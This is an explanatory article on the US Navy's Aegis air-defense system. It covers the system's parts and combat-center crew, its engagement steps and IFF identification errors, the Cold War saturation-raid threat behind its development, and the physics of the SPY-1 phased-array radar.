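# The Aegis combat system and its doctrine-controlled engagement modes

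## What Aegis is and who operates it

Aegis is the US Navy's computer-controlled system for finding, tracking and shooting down aircraft and missiles that attack its ships. It connects a warship's main radar to the computers that aim its weapons, to the missile launchers and to the screens the crew uses in combat. The Navy named it after the shield of Zeus, developed it during the 1970s and first sent it to sea in 1983, aboard the cruiser Ticonderoga. Crews can also use it against surface ships and submarines.

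The crew decides how much of the work the computers do. An older Navy training text, *Fire Control Systems*, describes Aegis as the first Navy system capable of a "fully automatic reaction to intense air warfare". Operators get that reaction by entering doctrine statements, which are rules that specify what the computers do with any object meeting set conditions, but they can also leave every shot to a person.

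### Ships and navies

The Ticonderoga-class cruisers and Arleigh Burke-class destroyers are the two classes of American warship that carry Aegis. The three Zumwalt-class ships are the only US cruisers or destroyers without it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025).

Five of the 27 cruisers remain in service. *Tico updates* (2026), a July post on the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, lists six that would stay active after the cruiser Shiloh retired. One of those six, Lake Erie, had its decommissioning ceremony on September 25, according to Naval Today's *US Navy decommissions two Ticonderoga-class cruisers* (2026). The remaining five include Gettysburg, one of three cruisers that the Navy decided to keep past their planned service lives, as it announced in *SECNAV Announces Service Life Extensions for 3 Cruisers* (2024).

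The destroyers are far more numerous, and American yards are still building them. The U.S. Navy's *Destroyers (DDG 51)* (2026) lists 74 delivered by July 2026, and the Navy commissioned at least one more, the Ted Stevens, in October, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Commissions Flight III Destroyer USS Ted Stevens* (2026). With the cruisers, the American total is at least 80 ships. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) gives an older count, from about 2017, of 84 ships, including 22 cruisers. The fleet is therefore about the same size, but nearly all of it is now destroyers. They are about 510 feet long, and the recent versions have crews of 330 to 360.

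Japan, South Korea, Australia, Spain and Norway also have Aegis ships. Canada has chosen Aegis for its River-class destroyers, whose combat system design was still changing in October (Scott, 2026, *Canada pivots River-class Destroyer combat system to Aegis and MOTS solutions*). Japan is building a new type of ship specifically for missile defense, and the first had just received its radar mast in August (Trevithick, 2026, *Japan's First Dedicated Missile Defense Warship Is A Monster*). Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, puts the worldwide total at more than 120 ships (*Aegis Combat System*), a round figure that may still include cruisers the United States has retired. Two land sites, in Romania and Poland, also use Aegis against ballistic missiles.

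### The parts of the system

The training text divides Aegis into nine elements. Seven of them matter for following an engagement, counting the two kinds of launcher as one.

| Element | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| SPY-1 radar | Searches in all directions, tracks what it finds and sends steering corrections to missiles in flight. The newest destroyers have a more capable radar, SPY-6. |
| Command and Decision | Combines data from the radar and other sensors into tracks, manages identification queries, applies doctrine statements and orders engagements. |
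| Weapons control system | Schedules each engagement, calculates when to fire and where the missile should meet its target, and assesses the result. |
| Illuminators | Separate radars that light up a target so that a missile can home on the reflection. |
| Launcher | Holds the missiles and fires them. On all the ships now in service it is a set of vertical cells in the hull. |
| Standard Missile | The family of interceptors that the ship fires. |
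| Displays | Show the tracks on a map, with coastlines and the zones in which the crew may release weapons. |

A track is the computer's running record of one detected object's position, heading and speed, and of what the crew believes it to be. The Navy's fact file puts Aegis's capacity at more than 100 targets at a time. Another page of training material, *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, describes the radar as tracking hundreds. A ship has only a few illuminators (four in the arrangement on that page), so it can track far more objects than it can illuminate at once.

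The two remaining elements are a training simulator and a monitor that tests the equipment continuously. When a part fails, the system switches to a backup automatically, and for this reason the training text, which is decades old, rates Aegis the most reliable system in the fleet. A former destroyer commander quoted in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) said that the systems a crew relies on regularly go down, and that "it does not take much" for a radar to crash. The officer spoke anonymously and was talking about all of a warship's systems, not only Aegis.

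### The people in the combat information center

The crew runs Aegis from the combat information center, a dim room full of screens where 10 to 20 sailors stand watch at a time. They wear headsets, typically with a different voice circuit in each ear. A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that the room would look calm to an outsider.

The captain is responsible for everything the ship fires but can't stay in the room day and night, so a tactical action officer stands watch there on the captain's behalf. According to *Division Officer Training*, a Navy lesson sheet that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, the captain names qualified officers in writing and usually gives them authority to release weapons. In wartime the tactical action officer is in charge of the room. A watch officer, who has less authority, helps run it and takes charge during ordinary peacetime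 sailing.

Most of the other watchstanders either build the picture or act on it. The lesson sheet covers ships in general, and the titles vary from class to class, but the division of labor is much the same:

- Detector-trackers follow objects on the radar, and an identification operator works out what each one is. A tracking supervisor oversees them and keeps the data accurate.
- An electronic warfare team listens for radar and radio signals. A missile's own radar can give it away, and so can a patrol aircraft's.
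- Air controllers talk to friendly aircraft, checking them in and out of the area.
- A ship's weapons coordinator links the tactical action officer to the weapons, and passes engagement and firing orders to the missile and gun teams.

On Aegis cruisers, an anti-air warfare coordinator manages the air battle under the tactical action officer. A cruiser often also serves as air defense headquarters for a whole carrier group, and its watch team must then use a shared data link to agree on the identity of each track with the teams on other ships. The former destroyer commander explained that a commander can force an identity onto a track across the network even if another ship's team disagrees.

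Watch teams train together for months before a deployment, but the Navy moves people to new assignments on its own schedule. The same officer said it would be "a miracle" to keep one team intact from basic training to deployment.

### One engagement in five steps

Suppose that something takes off from a hostile coast and flies toward an aircraft carrier. An Aegis ship is nearby.

The radar first has to detect an incoming missile. The computer handles this, but people choose the settings. In the Red Sea, airborne sand and the local temperature can produce false returns that look like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanishing. Crews tune the system for their location and discard the false returns that remain. A crew that gets used to doing this may discard a real missile by mistake.

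Next, Command and Decision combines detections from the ship's different sensors into a single track for each aircraft. This step is also automatic. When a drone flies at nearly the same bearing and range as a friendly jet, the system or an operator may mistakenly swap their tracks, giving each the other's identity.

A watchstander then has to identify the object by selecting its track on the screen and examining it, a routine that crews call "hook and look". The watchstander makes a first guess from height, speed and direction. The former destroyer commander gave the example of an unknown track at 10,000 feet, moving toward the carrier at 340 knots, which would most likely be a Navy F-18 fighter returning to it. An answer to the ship's identification query, a radar signal of a known type, or word from an air controller should soon confirm that. Ballistic missiles are comparatively easy to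 identify because little else moves like them, while drones can be confused with airplanes because they fly in similar ways. The officer said these checks are hard for a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" for 15 aircraft with missiles and drones among them.

The fourth step is deciding whether to shoot and with what. In *The shield of the fleet*, an article from the Navy laboratory that tests Aegis, Watermolen (2025) writes that operators select the weapon and the weapons control system calculates the timing and the intercept point. This is accurate when a person makes the decision, but under some doctrine statements the computers make it instead, unless a person stops them.

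Finally, the ship fires a missile. The radar steers it for most of the flight. If the missile is an SM-2, the older air defense missile, an illuminator lights up the target near the end. The weapons control system then assesses whether the target is destroyed. If it is not, and there is time, the ship can fire again.

Watermolen lists the steps differently, as detection, tracking, engagement and firing. Leaving out a separate step for identification suits an article about how Aegis compresses the whole process into seconds. But it is a serious omission for anyone interested in mistakes, because a radar can measure an object's position and speed very precisely without showing whose it is.

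### What a missing IFF answer proves

The main tool for settling that question is IFF (identification friend or foe). The ship sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft automatically sends a coded reply. IFF has several modes, some military and one that airliners also use. A correct reply in the current friendly code is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly.

A missing reply is much weaker evidence. An enemy aircraft will not have the code, but a friendly one may have a transponder that is broken or switched off, and an airliner never has the military code. How much a missing reply should count depends on how often friends fail to reply. If they always answered, one missing reply would show that the aircraft was not friendly. If the ship's own equipment has failed, neither friends nor enemies will appear to reply, so the silence carries no information.

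That last case happened in December 2024, when the IFF system on Gettysburg malfunctioned and the ship shot down one of the fighters returning to the carrier it was guarding. The Washington Times (2025) reported from the Navy's investigation that operators who had just come on shift did not know about the fault, and that the returning F-18s appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) also reports the malfunction, along with a radar fault on the early-warning plane, which might otherwise have helped.

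A crew can also misidentify an aircraft by attributing another aircraft's reply to it. In 1988, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator on the cruiser Vincennes picked up a military-mode reply from a plane on the ground at an Iranian airfield and attributed it to an airliner that was taking off. The airliner was correctly sending the civilian mode, but Iranian military aircraft were known to send both modes, so the anti-air warfare coordinator accepted the mistaken match.

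### Layers of defense

A carrier group has several layers of defense, so no single weapon has to stop every attacker. An older FAS profile of Aegis puts the carrier's fighters farthest out, with cruisers and destroyers defending the area around the group. The ships' own first layer is the Standard Missile family. The SM-2 is for aircraft and cruise missiles. Its successor, the SM-6, can also stop ballistic missiles inside the atmosphere as they come down, and carries an explosive warhead that throws fragments. The SM-3 has no explosive warhead and destroys ballistic missiles in space by colliding with them.

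The ship can engage anything that gets past these with a smaller missile, the Evolved Sea Sparrow, and then with its 5-inch gun. Ships also carry electronic jammers and decoys to draw a missile away from the hull. These layers give the crew more than one chance to stop a missile, but in quick succession. A missile skimming the waves may not appear above the horizon until it is already within range of the outer layers.

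The last layer is Phalanx, a rotary 20-millimeter gun with its own radars. In its own automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without a track from SPY-1 or an order from Command and Decision. A person has to switch that mode on beforehand. The former destroyer commander listed a badly aligned Phalanx among the small faults that could let a missile through.

In a single raid, a ship might launch a missile on an officer's order and, a minute later, its gun might fire automatically, without anyone ordering it to. "Aegis fired" is therefore a poor description of any engagement, because it omits which of the five steps a person performed and which a computer did.

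## The Soviet saturation raid and the decision to build Aegis

The US Navy built Aegis to protect its aircraft carriers from saturation raids, in which more missiles arrive together than the defenders can engage in the time available. The Soviet Union, which had no carrier fleet to match the American one, planned to stop the carriers with missiles launched from bombers, submarines and surface ships. By 1957 the Navy could foresee that its new air defense ships would be too slow and too easily overwhelmed.

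### The raid

The bombers are the best documented part of the plan. Tokarev, a former Soviet naval officer, describes their role in *Kamikazes*. The Soviet Navy at first planned to send one or two regiments against each carrier, with up to 70 Tu-16 bombers, which NATO called Badgers. In the early 1980s it raised this to a division of about 100 Badgers and newer Tu-22M Backfires per carrier, with 70 to 80 of them carrying missiles.

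The Backfire could fly at almost twice the speed of sound, and its Kh-22 missile at three times the speed of sound. The Kh-22 was more than 11 meters long and weighed almost six tons. It had a range of 400 kilometers and carried about a ton of explosive or a nuclear warhead. A Backfire could in theory carry three, but experienced crews insisted on one, because missiles under the wings reduced its speed and range too much. A division would therefore have launched about 70 or 80 missiles at a carrier group.

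American accounts also describe attacks by ships and submarines. In the *Maritime Security Dialogue* at CSIS, a Washington research institute, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan described large missile raids from Soviet warships or Backfire bombers that would reach a carrier group almost simultaneously. Druggan ran the Aegis ballistic missile defense program. Hone, Smith and Easton describe saturation attacks by aircraft and submarines in *The Politics of Developing the Aegis Combat System, Pt. 1*.

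Tokarev gives reasons to doubt that bombers, ships and submarines could have timed their missiles to arrive together. Bomber units hardly trained with ships or submarines, and radio contact between them often failed because of wrong frequencies or call signs. The navy also had only two-thirds of the bomber divisions it needed. The air force was to supply the rest, and its crews disliked flying far out over the ocean. But a single bomber division could launch enough missiles to saturate a carrier group without help from ships or submarines. According to the Lowy Institute's summary of Tokarev's article, the planners expected to lose half the bombers. Tokarev joined the navy only in 1988, as a communications officer, so much of the earlier history must be secondhand.

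### From the horizon to the ship

How long the defenders have depends first on how high the missile flies. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. With the radar at height *h*₁ and the missile at *h*₂, both in meters, the greatest distance in kilometers at which the radar can see the missile is about

4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. An object at an altitude of 10,000 meters comes into view of a radar 15 meters above the water at a range of about 430 kilometers. A ship could in principle track a high-flying Kh-22 for its entire flight of about seven and a half minutes, if the Soviets did not jam the radar.

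A ship's radar can't detect a missile flying 5 meters above the waves until it is 25 kilometers away. The missile arrives 84 seconds later if it flies at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, and 30 seconds later if it flies at 850 meters per second. Doubling the height of the radar would add less than eight seconds of warning against the faster missile.

The ships of the 1960s could not fire in that time, so either of the low-flying missiles would have hit a ship before the ship fired. Emch's *Air Defense for the Fleet* puts the usual delay between first detection and launch at two minutes, even in good conditions. Sailors watched a radar screen for a blip and called out its position, and other sailors plotted it by hand. A senior officer assigned the target to a weapon by voice. Another operator then found the same target on another screen and passed its position to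 a fire control radar, which had to search for it with a beam 1.5 degrees wide. The search took about 15 seconds if the operators knew the target's height, and 30 or more if they did not. Gussow and Prettyman's *Typhon* reports that the whole sequence could take several minutes in bad conditions.

Suppose instead that the ship can fire ten seconds after detection, and that its interceptor averages twice the speed of sound. The interceptor meets the slower missile about 15 kilometers away, and the crew has time to fire again if it misses. It meets the faster missile about 7 kilometers away. If the interceptor misses that one, the missile hits the ship less than nine seconds later, before another interceptor can leave the launcher.

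### One director, one target

Even a very quick crew could not have engaged more targets at once than the ship had fire control radars. The older ships, which carried Terrier, Tartar and Talos missiles, needed a separate director for each target. A director was a fire control radar on a swiveling mount that followed the target and guided the missile from launch to impact. The naval historian Norman Friedman sums up the rule as "one director, one channel" in Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty*. The directors had to sit on the ship's centerline, where they competed with other radars for space. Friedman puts the limit at about six per ship, and ships rarely reached it.

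Terrier and Tartar ships had two or four. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound takes more than a minute to cover 20 nautical miles (37 kilometers), so a ship with four directors could complete fewer than four engagements a minute at that range. The Navy had already fitted as many directors as its ships could hold. (Aegis got around the limit by using a separate illuminator only near the end of the missile's flight.)

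Farris and Hunt, in *Battle Group Air Defense Analysis*, worked out in 1981 what a raid of 60 missiles would demand of much faster ships. They wanted an 80 percent chance that no ship suffered damage, and they assumed that any missile that got through had a 50 percent chance of causing some. If *P* is the probability that the defenders destroy any one missile, then

0.8 = [1 − 0.5 × (1 − *P*)]⁶⁰

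so *P* must be just over 0.99. With interceptors that hit half the time, the defenders need seven shots per target, or 420 for the raid.

Ships need far fewer interceptors if they have time to check the result between shots. A ship that fires four interceptors, and then three more only if all four miss, reaches the same probability with an average of 4.2 per target. Defending against the raid then takes about 251 interceptors instead of 420. Quick reactions therefore save ammunition, because they leave time to see whether the first shots hit before firing more.

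Farris and Hunt then calculated how many targets a group of ships could handle:

*N* = *R* × *T* × *S* ÷ *e*

*R* is the number of engagements each ship can make per minute, *T* is the time available in minutes, *S* is the number of ships and *e* is the average number of engagements per target. They assumed ten engagements a minute, with two interceptors fired in each. Two interceptors together have a 75 percent chance of success, and the ship gets a second try if they miss, so *e* is 1.25. If all the missiles arrive together and each ship has one minute, it can handle 8. Five ships can handle 40, which leaves 20 of the 60. But if the raid is spread over four minutes, each ship has five minutes and can handle 40 by itself.

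These inputs are all assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to most of them. But the example explains why the Navy still wanted fighters far from the carrier, since even fighters that fail to stop a raid can upset its timing. *The Kamikaze Throughline* (Pitrof, 2025) traces the principle of engaging attackers as far out as possible to the Navy's early failures against Japanese suicide aircraft.

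### Typhon, the first attempt

In May 1957 the Navy asked the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which had led the development of its existing missiles, to study the air threat of the 1970s. The laboratory spent six months on its answer, which became a program called Typhon. One radar with electronically steered beams would replace a ship's separate search radars and directors. It would search the sky, track several hundred targets and guide missiles at the same time. (Hone and colleagues give a figure of 20 targets.) A missile with a range of 200 nautical miles would attack bombers and jamming aircraft, and another with a range of 40 nautical miles would attack closer targets. The designers specified a ten-second reaction time and a launch every ten seconds for the shorter-range missile.

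The electronics of the early 1960s were inadequate for Typhon. The prototype radar needed 3,400 high-power amplifier tubes, and the computers of the time could barely keep pace with a radar. Terrier, Tartar and Talos were working so badly at sea that people called them the "terrible Ts". In 1962 the Navy cancelled the planned Typhon cruiser and moved the money into repairing those three missiles. It cancelled the rest of the program in November 1963, according to Gussow and Prettyman. Flanagan and Sweet's *Aegis* dates the end of the whole program to 1962, possibly because the cruiser was cancelled that year.

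The two accounts also disagree about how well Typhon worked. Flanagan and Sweet write that the design performed as expected but that industry could not produce it. Gussow and Prettyman, who both worked on Typhon, write that the prototype radar was unreliable and could not detect aircraft far enough away when engineers tested it aboard the Norton Sound, an old seaplane tender that the Navy used for trials. Their account is more convincing because it is less flattering to their own work.

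### The Advanced Surface Missile System

The Navy still needed the capability Typhon had been meant to provide, and in 1963 it issued a formal requirement for an Advanced Surface Missile System. The new system was to be simpler and cheaper than Typhon and fit on smaller ships. Seven industrial teams submitted designs, and in 1965 a group under Frederic Withington, a rear admiral called back from retirement, combined their ideas into one system. Flanagan and Sweet write that its layout was substantially the same as that of the system the Navy was installing in Ticonderoga in 1981.

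The project was then delayed while the Army and Navy considered sharing the missile system that became Patriot. They decided a fully common system was impractical, and by 1967 the Defense Department had authorized the Navy to continue on its own.

On October 21 of that year, a small Egyptian missile boat sank the Israeli warship Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles. The boat fired four missiles, and 47 of the Eilat's crew died, according to Lockheed Martin's *AEGIS, Shield of the Fleet*. Defense Media Network's *U.S. Navy Missile Defense* (2012), by retired Navy captain George Galdorisi, treats the sinking as the event that made the Navy hurry. The idea came earlier, since Withington's group had finished two years before, but the sinking made it hard to keep treating antiship missiles as a problem for the 1970s.

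Three companies competed over the detailed design in 1968. In December 1969 the Navy chose RCA as the main contractor and renamed the system Aegis. The Applied Physics Laboratory had spent the intervening years reducing the technical risk, mainly by building an experimental radar called AMFAR.

### Why a short reaction time required automation

The 1969 plan for Aegis set a minimum value for each main measure of performance, and the Defense Department could end the program if it missed one. Flanagan and Sweet list five "cornerstones" behind these measures: fast reaction time, firepower, resistance to jamming and clutter, availability, and area coverage. In a 1973 briefing that Druggan read from, reaction time had dropped to second, behind performance in bad weather and under jamming. Druggan added that reaction time "leads to some level of automation".

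By 1969 the Navy had good evidence that human operators were the slow part of its air defense. In a large exercise late that year, the defending force expected an attack from the south, and heavy strikes flew over it unopposed from the north. The raiders were visible in recordings of the ships' radar signals. Dobbins and Luke, in *From Kamikaze to Aegis*, report that in other exercises and operations, too, the radars generally detected the targets but the operators could not keep up with them. Emch, who helped analyze the 1969 exercise, concluded that human detection and tracking was "totally inadequate". Emch's laboratory was developing the automatic replacement, so it had an interest in that conclusion, but it also had the recordings, which it played to visiting officers.

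Meanwhile, the Navy had started to shorten the reaction time of its existing ships. Engineers reviewed every step between detection and firing to find those a crew could skip when the threat was serious enough. They built these shortcuts into "quick-reaction" modes. On the few ships with computerized displays, adding the modes required only a software change.

Withington's group went further for the new system, requiring a radar that would search, establish tracks and guide missiles "fully automatically", according to Irzinski in *APL Contributions to Aegis*. Automating those tasks does not settle who orders the shot. By the earlier arithmetic, a person would have little time to decide. If an officer takes ten seconds, on top of the ten seconds for the equipment, the interceptor meets the slower missile about 13 kilometers away but the faster one less than 4 kilometers away. If the officer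 takes twenty seconds, the faster missile hits the ship before the interceptor can leave the launcher.

So a designer could keep a human decision in most engagements, but would struggle to keep one in the fastest. In 1961 and 1962, the laboratory had tested whether naval commanders would accept a computer's recommendations during a week of simulated air battles with jamming. The commanders responded well, though accepting recommendations is a much smaller step than letting the computer fire. Two decades later, *Aegis* (Flanagan and Luke, 1981) described a radar that supported engagements from detection through interception "without operator intervention".

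### Disputes over cost and testing

Wayne Meyer, a Navy captain trained as an engineer, took over the Aegis project in 1970 and ran it through the rest of its development. Meyer's motto was "build a little, test a little, learn a lot". Clare (2018), in *History of the Aegis Program at Dahlgren*, recalls that Meyer had a reputation for treating people harshly and deeply distrusted Navy laboratories, which Meyer thought wanted the program's money but not its direction. A few days after Clare was chosen to lead Aegis work at one of these laboratories, Meyer's staff called late on a Sunday night to summon Clare to a meeting in New Jersey the next morning. Clare drove there overnight and later learned that the call had been a test.

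Much of the early opposition came from within the Navy. According to Hone and colleagues, the official responsible for development in the Navy's procurement command recommended stopping work on RCA's radar, arguing that its benefits would not justify its cost. The admiral in charge of surface warfare replied that the project had already cut the radar's weight, power needs and cost drastically, and would cut them further. The Secretary of Defense had ordered some of this simplification when approving the program in 1969. Irzinski describes how engineers then reduced the radar from four transmitters to two and from two signal processors to one.

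Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the Navy, had to settle the argument. Aegis was taking up much of the budget for engineering development, and he also had to replace hundreds of destroyers left over from World War II. In December 1971 he asked for a cheaper, reduced version. Meyer's office had already considered and rejected one, and Zumwalt thought about cancelling the project.

Two events in 1972 helped save Aegis. Navy auditors praised Meyer's management in March, though this did not resolve the complaint that Aegis cost too much. In July, the Navy's powered flights of its own new antiship missile, the Harpoon, showed how capable such weapons were becoming. Aegis was the only medium-range system that could shoot them down. Zumwalt approved a production schedule in November.

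In 1974 a congressional conference committee threatened to withhold future money unless Aegis passed tests at sea under operational conditions, with only the ship's own crew maintaining it. Meyer used the Norton Sound, which had earlier carried the Typhon radar. According to Flanagan and Luke, on May 16, 1974, Aegis automatically detected, tracked and intercepted two drone aircraft from the ship, and physically struck the second. More firings in January 1975 also succeeded, and the Secretary of the Navy released money that had been on hold. Hone and colleagues date the installation aboard the Norton Sound to the summer of 1974 and present it as Meyer's response to Congress. But Emch also puts the first intercepts in May, so the ship was probably ready before Congress made its demand.

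Flanagan and Luke count more than 50 targets engaged from the Norton Sound over the next six years. They report an "extraordinary success rate" without giving a figure, and say Aegis intercepted all of the most difficult targets the testers could provide. This is strong evidence that Aegis could find and hit individual targets quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could handle a saturation raid, since a single Soviet bomber division could have launched more missiles in one attack than Aegis had faced in six years of tests. In February 1981 the Navy's operational test command held a three-day exercise at a land site in New Jersey, where RCA had installed the system beneath a replica of a ship's superstructure, and recommended that production continue.

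### The fight over the hull

Aegis came closest to being canceled because of a dispute over which ship should carry it. In July 1974 Congress passed a law requiring nuclear power for the major warships of the Navy's strike forces. Admiral James Holloway, Zumwalt's successor, also favored a nuclear ship. Officials under the Secretary of Defense objected that each one would cost a projected $600 million, so the Navy would get too few.

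In January 1975 they decided not to request money for Aegis ships in the next budget. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee responded in May by tying Aegis research funds to a plan for a nuclear-powered ship. Meyer, by then a rear admiral, argued that a good weapon system should not be cancelled because of a dispute over which ship would carry it.

The House and Senate reached a compromise in September 1975, after President Ford promised to justify a conventionally powered ship in writing. The Navy would put Aegis on the existing hull of the Spruance-class destroyer, which ran on gas turbines. It also kept planning a nuclear cruiser, but that plan ended partly because Defense Secretary Harold Brown claimed that two of the conventional ships would cost the same as one nuclear cruiser. Meyer also gained from the dispute. In 1976 the Navy gave his office authority over the ships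 as well as the weapon system, so that the system's designers could also shape the ship around it.

Congress authorized the first ship in 1977. The Navy ordered it as a destroyer, reclassified it as a cruiser and commissioned it as Ticonderoga in January 1983, twenty years after the original requirement. According to Friedman, critics still thought Aegis was several steps beyond what was practical or useful, because much simpler systems had not worked entirely well. The Navy replied that Aegis would coordinate those simpler systems as well as fire its own missiles. By then the Soviet Navy was assigning 100 aircraft to attack each carrier instead of 70.

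## The SPY-1 radar and the path from detection to launch

The SPY-1 radar that Ticonderoga took to sea has four fixed, flat, eight-sided faces on the ship's superstructure. Each face covers a quarter of the sky, and a computer steers the beams electronically. A face can point a beam at one target and, about a thousandth of a second later, at another on the far side of its quarter. This lets one radar do most of what an older ship's search radars and directors did.

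### Steering a beam without moving the antenna

A phased array is an antenna made of many small elements that all radiate the same signal. GlobalSpec's *Phased Array Systems* gives an early SPY-1 face 4,352 elements for receiving and 4,096 for transmitting. If all the elements radiate in step, their wave crests line up straight ahead, and the energy leaves in a narrow beam at right angles to the face. If each element radiates slightly later than its neighbor, the crests line up off to one side, and the beam points that way.

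Engineers express the delay as a phase, meaning the wave's position in its cycle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. To steer the beam by an angle *θ*, the phase difference between neighboring elements has to be

Δ*φ* = 360° × (*d* ÷ *λ*) × sin *θ*

where *d* is the distance between the elements and *λ* is the wavelength. Forsyth, of the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, describes a weather radar that uses a SPY-1A antenna, the version on the first Aegis cruisers, at 3.2 gigahertz. The wavelength is then 9.4 centimeters. Suppose that the elements are half a wavelength apart, or 4.7 centimeters, which is a common choice. To steer the beam 30 degrees to the right, the phase difference must be 360° × 0.5 × 0.5 = 90°. Going from left to right, the computer sets the elements to delays of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and then 0 again, because a full cycle is the same as no delay. In the new direction,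 each element is 2.35 centimeters closer to the target than the one on its left. That is a quarter of a wavelength, so a delay of a quarter of a cycle makes all the crests reach the target together.

A device called a phase shifter applies the delay at each element. The early ones had 32 settings, 11.25 degrees apart. For most directions the computer has to round each delay to the nearest setting, but the errors largely average out over thousands of elements.

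Forsyth gives the beam's width as 1.5 degrees straight ahead and 2.1 degrees at 45 degrees to the side. The beam widens because the radar face looks narrower from an angle. At 45 degrees, the face's apparent width is 0.71 of its full width, and 1.5 ÷ 0.71 is 2.1. Because the radar has four faces, no beam has to point much more than 45 degrees to the side.

Even the narrower beam is 2.6 kilometers wide at 100 kilometers, which is much too coarse for aiming a missile. The receiver finds the target's position within the beam by comparing the sum of the signals from different parts of the array with their difference.

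### One radar for several jobs

According to the US National Academies, a phased-array radar usually moves its beam to a new position about every thousandth of a second. It spends most of that time waiting for echoes, since a pulse takes a full thousandth of a second to reach a target 150 kilometers away and return.

A quarter of the sky is about 5,200 square degrees, and a beam 1.5 degrees across covers about 2.25 of them, so one face has to look in about 2,300 directions. At a thousandth of a second each, a complete search takes 2.3 seconds by this rough estimate. Two faces share a transmitter, so searching with both takes 4.6 seconds. If the radar also updates 100 tracks once a second, that takes a tenth of its time and lengthens the search to 5.1 seconds. Sending a steering command to each of ten missiles every second would take another hundredth of its time.

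These figures are illustrative, and searching at longer ranges takes more time. But they show what the U.S. Navy means when it describes SPY-1 as searching, tracking and guiding missiles simultaneously. Each transmitter does these jobs in turn, fast enough that none is delayed for long.

SPY-1 can also check a detection immediately by sending several more beams in the same direction. Engineers call the result a firm track, a term they adopted in the late 1970s according to *Radar Development for Air and Missile Defense* (O'Haver, Barker and colleagues, 2018). A rotating antenna that turns 15 times a minute gets its next look at a target only after four seconds, and in that time a missile flying at 850 meters per second comes 3.4 kilometers closer.

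### AMFAR and the hurricane

In 1964 it was still doubtful whether a computer could run such a radar without filling its memory with false targets. The Applied Physics Laboratory spent the next five years working on AMFAR (the Advanced Multi-Function Array Radar), which it installed on the roof of one of its buildings. Chester Phillips describes the work in *AEGIS: Advanced Multi-Function Array Radar* (1981).

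Existing phase shifters were sensitive to temperature, so the laboratory made new ones from a garnet material that was much less sensitive. RCA's first design for the Aegis array later had temperature problems too, and engineers switched to one based on AMFAR's phase shifters. For the transmitter, the laboratory combined the output of many medium-power tubes, related to the one in a microwave oven, so the radar lost only a little power if one or two failed.

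The harder problem was picking out an aircraft among echoes from rain, hills and buildings. A long pulse helps the radar detect distant objects because it carries more energy, but it blurs their distance. The blur is

Δ*R* = *c* × *τ* ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light and *τ* is the length of the pulse. With a pulse of 100 microseconds, it is 15 kilometers. Two aircraft 10 kilometers apart would produce overlapping echoes.

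AMFAR used pulse compression to get around this. The transmitter changes the phase of the wave during the pulse, following a known code, and the receiver continuously compares the incoming signal with that code. The pieces of the sequence all add together only for the instant when the whole sequence lines up. In Phillips's example, each piece of the code lasts 0.2 microseconds, so the radar can measure distance to within about 30 meters while keeping the energy of a pulse 500 times as long. Random noise does not match the code, so it does not add up in the same way.

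Pulse compression does not remove a hill, which returns the code just as an aircraft does. For nearby land, AMFAR used moving-target filtering. The radar sends pulses in quick succession and subtracts each echo from the next. A hill returns the same echo every time, so the result is zero. An aircraft approaching at 300 meters per second moves 30 centimeters in a thousandth of a second, which shifts the phase of its echo and leaves something behind after the subtraction. (An aircraft flying across the beam is harder to separate from the hill, because its distance hardly changes.)

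The laboratory tried all this in the late summer of 1969, when the remains of Hurricane Camille passed south of Washington and brought heavy rain. Phillips shows photographs of the radar display. In the first, echoes from weather and land fill the screen out to 128 nautical miles (237 kilometers). Pulse compression removed the weather but left most of the land, and many aircraft became visible in a closer view. When the engineers turned on automatic detection, echoes from the nearby ground overloaded the computer. After they blocked detections in that area, the computer began tracking aircraft everywhere else. They then added moving-target filtering near the radar, and automatic tracking worked in all areas.

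This was a convincing demonstration, but it involved a single radar on a rooftop, without the motion of a ship or the sea around it. Phillips gives no count of missed aircraft or false tracks, and no comparison with human operators in the same rain. Yet the article concludes that the operator "is required only to establish zones and doctrine" and that the computer handles the rest far more accurately and promptly. Later experience at sea supports only part of this conclusion.

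AMFAR's other lasting contribution was its control program. Within each cycle of transmitting and receiving, the computer had to process the tracks, run tests and schedule what came next. SPY-1 uses the same method.

### From a track to a launch

The slower sea-skimming missile from the earlier arithmetic comes over the horizon 25 kilometers away at 300 meters per second. SPY-1 detects an echo, sends more beams to confirm it and opens a track. The radar's computer can now predict where the missile will be when the next beam goes out.

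Once the track has an identity, Command and Decision assesses how great a threat it is. Distance alone would be a poor way to rank threats, because a missile 50 kilometers away traveling at 850 meters per second would arrive in 59 seconds, before a closer, slower one that needs 84 seconds. Once the decision to engage is made, either by a person or through a doctrine statement, Command and Decision sends an engagement order to the weapons control system.

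The weapons control system has to find a point that the interceptor and the target will reach at the same moment. As before, the ship fires ten seconds after detection, when the target is 22 kilometers away, and its interceptor averages 680 meters per second. If the computer first guesses a flight of 30 seconds, the target will be 13 kilometers away at the end of it. The interceptor needs only 19 seconds to fly that far, so the computer tries 19 seconds next. The target will then be 16.3 kilometers away, which takes the interceptor 24 seconds to reach. After a few more rounds, the computer settles on a flight of 22 seconds and an intercept about 15 kilometers from the ship, which matches the earlier result.

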